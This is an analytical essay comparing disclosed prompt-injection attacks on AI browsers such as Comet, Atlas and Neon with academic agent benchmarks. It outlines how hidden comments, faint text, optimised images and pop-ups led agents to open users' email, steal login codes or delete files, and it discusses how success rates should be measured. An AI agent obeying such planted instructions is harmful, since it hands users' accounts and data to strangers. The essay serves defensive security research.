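| Knowledge of the user's task | A guess at a common request, such as a summary | The exact request (pop-up study, WASP), a correct guess (RedTeamCUA) or none (EIA, VPI-Bench) |
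| Access to the model | Use of the live product, with as many private tries as the finder wanted | Mostly a payload written in advance, without access to the model's parameters |
| Trigger | Asking for a summary, asking about a screenshot, opening a page or working on an issue | Researchers place the agent on the page or send it there |
| Logged-in accounts | Accounts on live sites, sometimes several at once | Invented users on copied sites, or saved pages with no account |
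| Concealment | Spoiler tag, faint or transparent text, or none | Usually none, except in EIA |
| Safeguards present | Whatever the vendor had switched on | Few, except in the tests of Operator and Anthropic's agent |
| Return channel for data | A public reply or an outside server | An outside server, a chat, a forum or shared storage, and none in the pop-up study |
| Harm shown | From a printed phrase to a stolen login code or remote control of a machine | From a click to deleted files and changed account settings, all in a sandbox |

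The disclosed attacks and the academic tests use very similar return channels. The two groups differ most in what the attacker controls and knows, and in how much of a real product the attack has to get through.

### Where the tests give the attacker more

In EIA, the attacker can rewrite the code of a shop or airline site that the user already trusts, whereas the Reddit attack on Comet needed only one comment. Brave controlled the whole page in its attacks on Fellou and Neon, but far more people can put up their own page than can alter a well-known shop's. *WAInjectBench* sorts attackers into website owners and malicious users, which puts a stranger who sets up a web page in the same group as someone who has broken into a shop's site. The distinction is also hard to apply, since the paper's table lists the attacker in VPI-Bench as a malicious user but its text describes the same attacker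 as the website's owner.

WASP is much closer to the disclosed attacks, but it puts the payload in the body of the issue or post that the agent has to handle. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* changes two of its examples so that the payload is in a stranger's comment within a harmless discussion, and calls this the weakest position an attacker can have. Brave's Reddit comment was in the same position. A commenter has few permissions, but a payload in a comment may still be as effective against an agent. *MUZZLE* (2026), which automatically searches for attacks on copies of web applications, found that replies worked better than titles or post bodies on its forum, with a similar pattern on a code-hosting site. Several of its attacks succeeded only once or twice, so the ranking is tentative.

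Some researchers also give their attacker access to the model's parameters. WebInject, one of the attacks covered by *WAInjectBench*, uses them to work out which small changes to a page's pixels will produce the action the attacker wants. It succeeded up to 99.9 per cent of the time. An outsider can't do this directly to a closed commercial model. Brave got Comet to follow instructions written in pale letters on a yellow background without knowing how Comet read them. Optimised images show how fragile these models can be, but they are weak evidence of how often an attacker without access to the parameters would succeed.

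An attacker's knowledge of the screen can matter as much as knowledge of the task. By default, Zhang and colleagues' pop-up gave the desktop agent the exact coordinates to click. When they replaced the coordinates with "click here", the attack's success rate fell from 93 to 11 per cent for an agent that saw only screenshots, because it struggled to find the spot. For an agent that also had the accessibility tree, the rate fell only from 92 to 73 per cent. An advertiser would rarely know where an advert will appear on a stranger's screen.

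*On Task, Off Track* (2026) goes further by giving the program that writes its attacks the user's request, the surrounding text, an example of an acceptable answer and the criteria for checking the result. The paper acknowledges that this is more information than the request alone.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the agent's prompt templates and tools. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. The assumption is defensible because a defence that survives a well-informed attacker should also survive one who knows less. But readers can be misled if they take the resulting success rate as a forecast of what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

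Product features also make some of these assumptions more realistic than they seem. When a browser has a summarise button, the attacker knows the likely request in advance and can write a payload in a Reddit thread to fit it without knowing anything about the user. WASP's assumption that the attacker knows the task is therefore reasonable for summaries, but much less so for a request to compare three hotels and book the cheapest.

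The researchers also make sure that the target exists. If a payload in VPI-Bench asks for bank details, they have already put a file of invented bank details on the computer. Liao, Jones and colleagues likewise name particular files in their payloads, and reasonably argue that an attacker could guess common names and that a test needs a definite target. In the disclosed attacks, too, the person filming the demonstration has logged in to the right accounts beforehand.

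### Where the tests give the attacker less

A real browser gives an attacker more to steal than the academic tests do. The payload on Reddit led Comet to a Perplexity account and a Gmail inbox, both unrelated to the thread. Most of WASP's attacker goals concern the site that contains the payload, such as deleting the user's GitLab project. RedTeamCUA connects a website to the user's files but not to the user's other accounts. The Comet attack was serious because a comment on a public forum gave access to email, and these tests can miss that kind of access.

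Claude had to log in first in WASP, but a hijacked Comet would not have had to, because AI browsers normally start already logged in to the user's accounts.

Several disclosed attacks depended on features that none of the five evaluations includes, such as the prefilled question in CometJacking, Atlas's combined address bar, ChatGPT's memory and Comet's screenshot questions. A researcher who tests only the underlying model, or an agent built around it, will not find these attacks, however many payloads the test contains.

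The most common limitation of the academic tests is their use of a single fixed payload. *ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes a way of restricting browser agents, found WASP's attacks too weak to test a defence properly. It replaced the injected text with 12 scripts that carried out the attacker's goals on GitLab directly, as if the agent had been completely hijacked. This works well for testing limits on the agent's actions because the result doesn't depend on which payloads the model resists, but it can't show how often hijacking occurs.

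Chen and colleagues instead let their attacker revise the payload, and the attacks succeeded in 79 per cent of cases on average. Another model analysed a record of each failed run and generated an explanation of what had gone wrong, which is help that an outside attacker might not have.

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) is the closest academic counterpart to the disclosures, because it tested popular AI browsers and assistant extensions with attacks that changed from round to round. By the tenth round, the products failed in 58 to 74 per cent of cases. The paper also gives a formula for how often attacks written by advanced models get through by round *i*:

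1 − e^(−0.23*i*)

This gives 21 per cent in the first round and 90 per cent by the tenth. The second figure is well above the measured failure rates, so the formula is a poor guide to the exact level of risk, but it does show how different a product can look after one attempt and after ten.

The disclosed attacks do not always demonstrate more harm than the academic tests. Evtimov and colleagues criticise tests in which the attacker only gets an agent to print a silly phrase, because this doesn't show that the agent would do anything damaging. The Google Doc attack on Atlas showed no more than this, whereas WASP's end-to-end rate counts only attacks in which the agent completes the attacker's goal.

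### An invented example of 10,000 visitors

The differences matter because an attack succeeds only when several conditions are met in sequence, and most tests measure only the last one. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose 10,000 people visit a page with malicious instructions in its comments. Two per cent ask an AI browser for a summary, 60 per cent of those are logged in to the accounts the attack needs, and the agent follows the instructions in 10 per cent of those cases.

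| Condition | Share of the previous row | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the page | | 10,000 |
| Asks an AI browser for a summary | 2% | 200 |
| Has the necessary accounts open | 60% | 120 |
| The agent obeys the payload and finishes the attack | 10% | 12 |

The expected number of victims is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 12, or about one visitor in 830. A test that starts on the page with the accounts open would give an attack success rate of 10 per cent. That rate is correct, but it measures only the last factor, so multiplying it by the number of visitors would give 1,000 victims, which is far too many.

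Each share has to apply to the people left in the row above. People who use an AI browser every day may be more likely than others to stay logged in to all their accounts, so a survey of all internet users could give the wrong figure for the third row. If the test also assumes that the attacker has guessed the user's task, the chain needs another condition. If the guess is right a quarter of the time and the attack never works otherwise, the expected number of victims falls from 12 to three, but the test result is still 10 per cent.

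A vendor can also make the product more dangerous while making the model safer. Suppose the vendor halves the rate at which the agent obeys the attacker's instructions, to 5 per cent, but changes the browser to send every page to the model as soon as it opens, much as Fellou did when a user asked it to visit a site. If 5 per cent of the visitors use this browser, the second row now has 500 people, the third has 300, and 15 people lose data, which is more than before the changes.

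*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which tests agents in simulated environments, argues that publishing its attacks carries limited risk, partly because an attacker can plant content but can't control whether or when an agent reads it. This is true of any one victim, but the attacker can improve the odds by choosing the page carefully, or send a particular person an email or calendar invitation.

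### What the disclosures leave out

Researchers who disclose attacks seldom report the attempts that failed. Rehberger did report failed attempts in his Embrace The Red post on Operator, where he also calls his demonstrations representative but not comprehensive. Most of the other reports describe a successful run without giving the number of attempts.

An attack that rarely works can still succeed in a single run. In another invented case, a tester tries 20 wordings once each, and every one has a 3 per cent chance of working. The chance of at least one success is about 46 per cent (1 − 0.97²⁰). A published video of that success would look the same as one of an attack that works every time.

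The people who find these flaws also choose which products to test and report on. Chaikin and Sahib write that Brave examined several existing agents, including Comet and an extension called Nanobrowser, but their post describes only what they found in Comet. Readers can't tell whether Nanobrowser resisted the same attack or Brave spent less time on it. Comet has the longest list of published flaws in part because it was early and well known, so many people wanted to test it. The number of disclosures is therefore a bad way to rank browsers by safety, and a browser with none may have attracted little attention.

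Most of those who found the disclosed attacks either competed with the vendor or sold security products. This probably affects which products they test and how they describe the danger more than it affects whether their demonstrations are real, since vendors reproduced or fixed several of the flaws. Academic researchers have incentives too, because a paper in which most attacks fail may be harder to publish, and some of the evaluations come from companies that make AI models or browsers.

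Vendors can also change a product without notice, so a disclosure may describe a version that no longer exists by the time people read it. Researchers who test a named version of a model avoid some of this problem until the company retires that version, but they can't keep the rest of a live browser from changing.

### Whether one working attack is enough

Security researchers can reasonably reply to these complaints that if a flaw lets a stranger read someone's email, one reliable method is enough to show that the flaw exists. The vendor should then fix it whether or not anyone has measured a success rate, just as nobody would expect a representative sample of attacks before repairing a faulty login page. Vardanyan makes a related argument that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking and company software.

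A vendor should act on a disclosed attack that works, even if attacks have a low average success rate on a benchmark. Such averages are often cited in response to disclosures, but averaging over hundreds of weak payloads does not make the one that works, such as LayerX's puzzle game, any less dangerous.

The disclosures rarely establish that an attack is "reliable", however, and that condition is important. Opera reproduced Brave's attack on Neon in only 10 per cent of attempts, which was a fair point about reliability, though Opera found it too reassuring. The argument is also little help to users and companies who already accept some risk. They may want to know which of two browsers is safer, whether an update helped, or whether to let an agent use a work account, all of which depends on how often attacks succeed and under what conditions. Taken literally, Vardanyan's standard would rule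 out any agent with access to email, since no vendor can promise a rate of zero. Some people will reasonably accept that conclusion, but anyone who doesn't will need measurements of how often attacks succeed.

### What researchers and vendors could report

Part of the problem is vocabulary. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, propose nine ways of describing an injection:

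- whether the system trusts its source
- whether the attacker splits it across several inputs
- whether the user can see it
- whether a person could understand it once it was visible
- whether it takes effect only under a stated condition
- whether it is meant to change the agent itself, for example by altering its memory
- whether it relates to the topic of the user's request
- whether it aims to change the agent's choice of tools or only the content of its output
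- whether it aims to disrupt the user's task or leave it intact

They used this scheme on six attacks against real systems and nine benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks covered a narrow range, and all nine together left 13 per cent of the possible pairings of categories untested. The gap mattered in practice, because when Chang and colleagues used the scheme to vary 40 cases from AgentDojo, an established benchmark, some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed.

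The scheme would make it easier to tell when a benchmark has no test resembling a disclosed attack. But it classifies the attacker's text in its context, and none of its nine entries records which accounts were open, whether a confirmation prompt appeared or how the stolen data got out. Chang and colleagues also exclude instructions that come directly from the user, which makes CometJacking hard to place.

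A disclosure would be much easier to compare with a test if it also gave:

- the number of runs and successes with the final wording, and how many other wordings the researchers had tried
- the user's exact request, the accounts that were open and the page on which the agent started
- the date, the product version and the model, if known
- the safeguards that were on and what each of them did
- how far each run got, from reading the payload to completing the theft

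Researchers could publish all of this without publishing the payload. They could also repeat the same number of runs after a fix, which would better show how well the patch worked.

Academic papers already report some of this information. *RedTeamCUA* comes closest to reporting all of it, with separate results for attempts, navigation and the user's response to Operator's checks. Figures in other papers need clearer labels. *WAInjectBench*, for example, gives WASP's attack success rate as 97.6 per cent, which is WASP's highest hijack rate.

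Vendors could do the most to connect the two kinds of evidence, because they can run a disclosed attack hundreds of times on the old and new versions of the whole product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that Perplexity had published research on defences against prompt injection but no methods or results for a safety evaluation of Comet itself. Vendors may also be the only ones who know how many people ask for a summary, and how many of those have their email open in the same browser. Without those two figures, outsiders can't tell how many people an attack would reach, even though they can measure the last step of the chain quite precisely.
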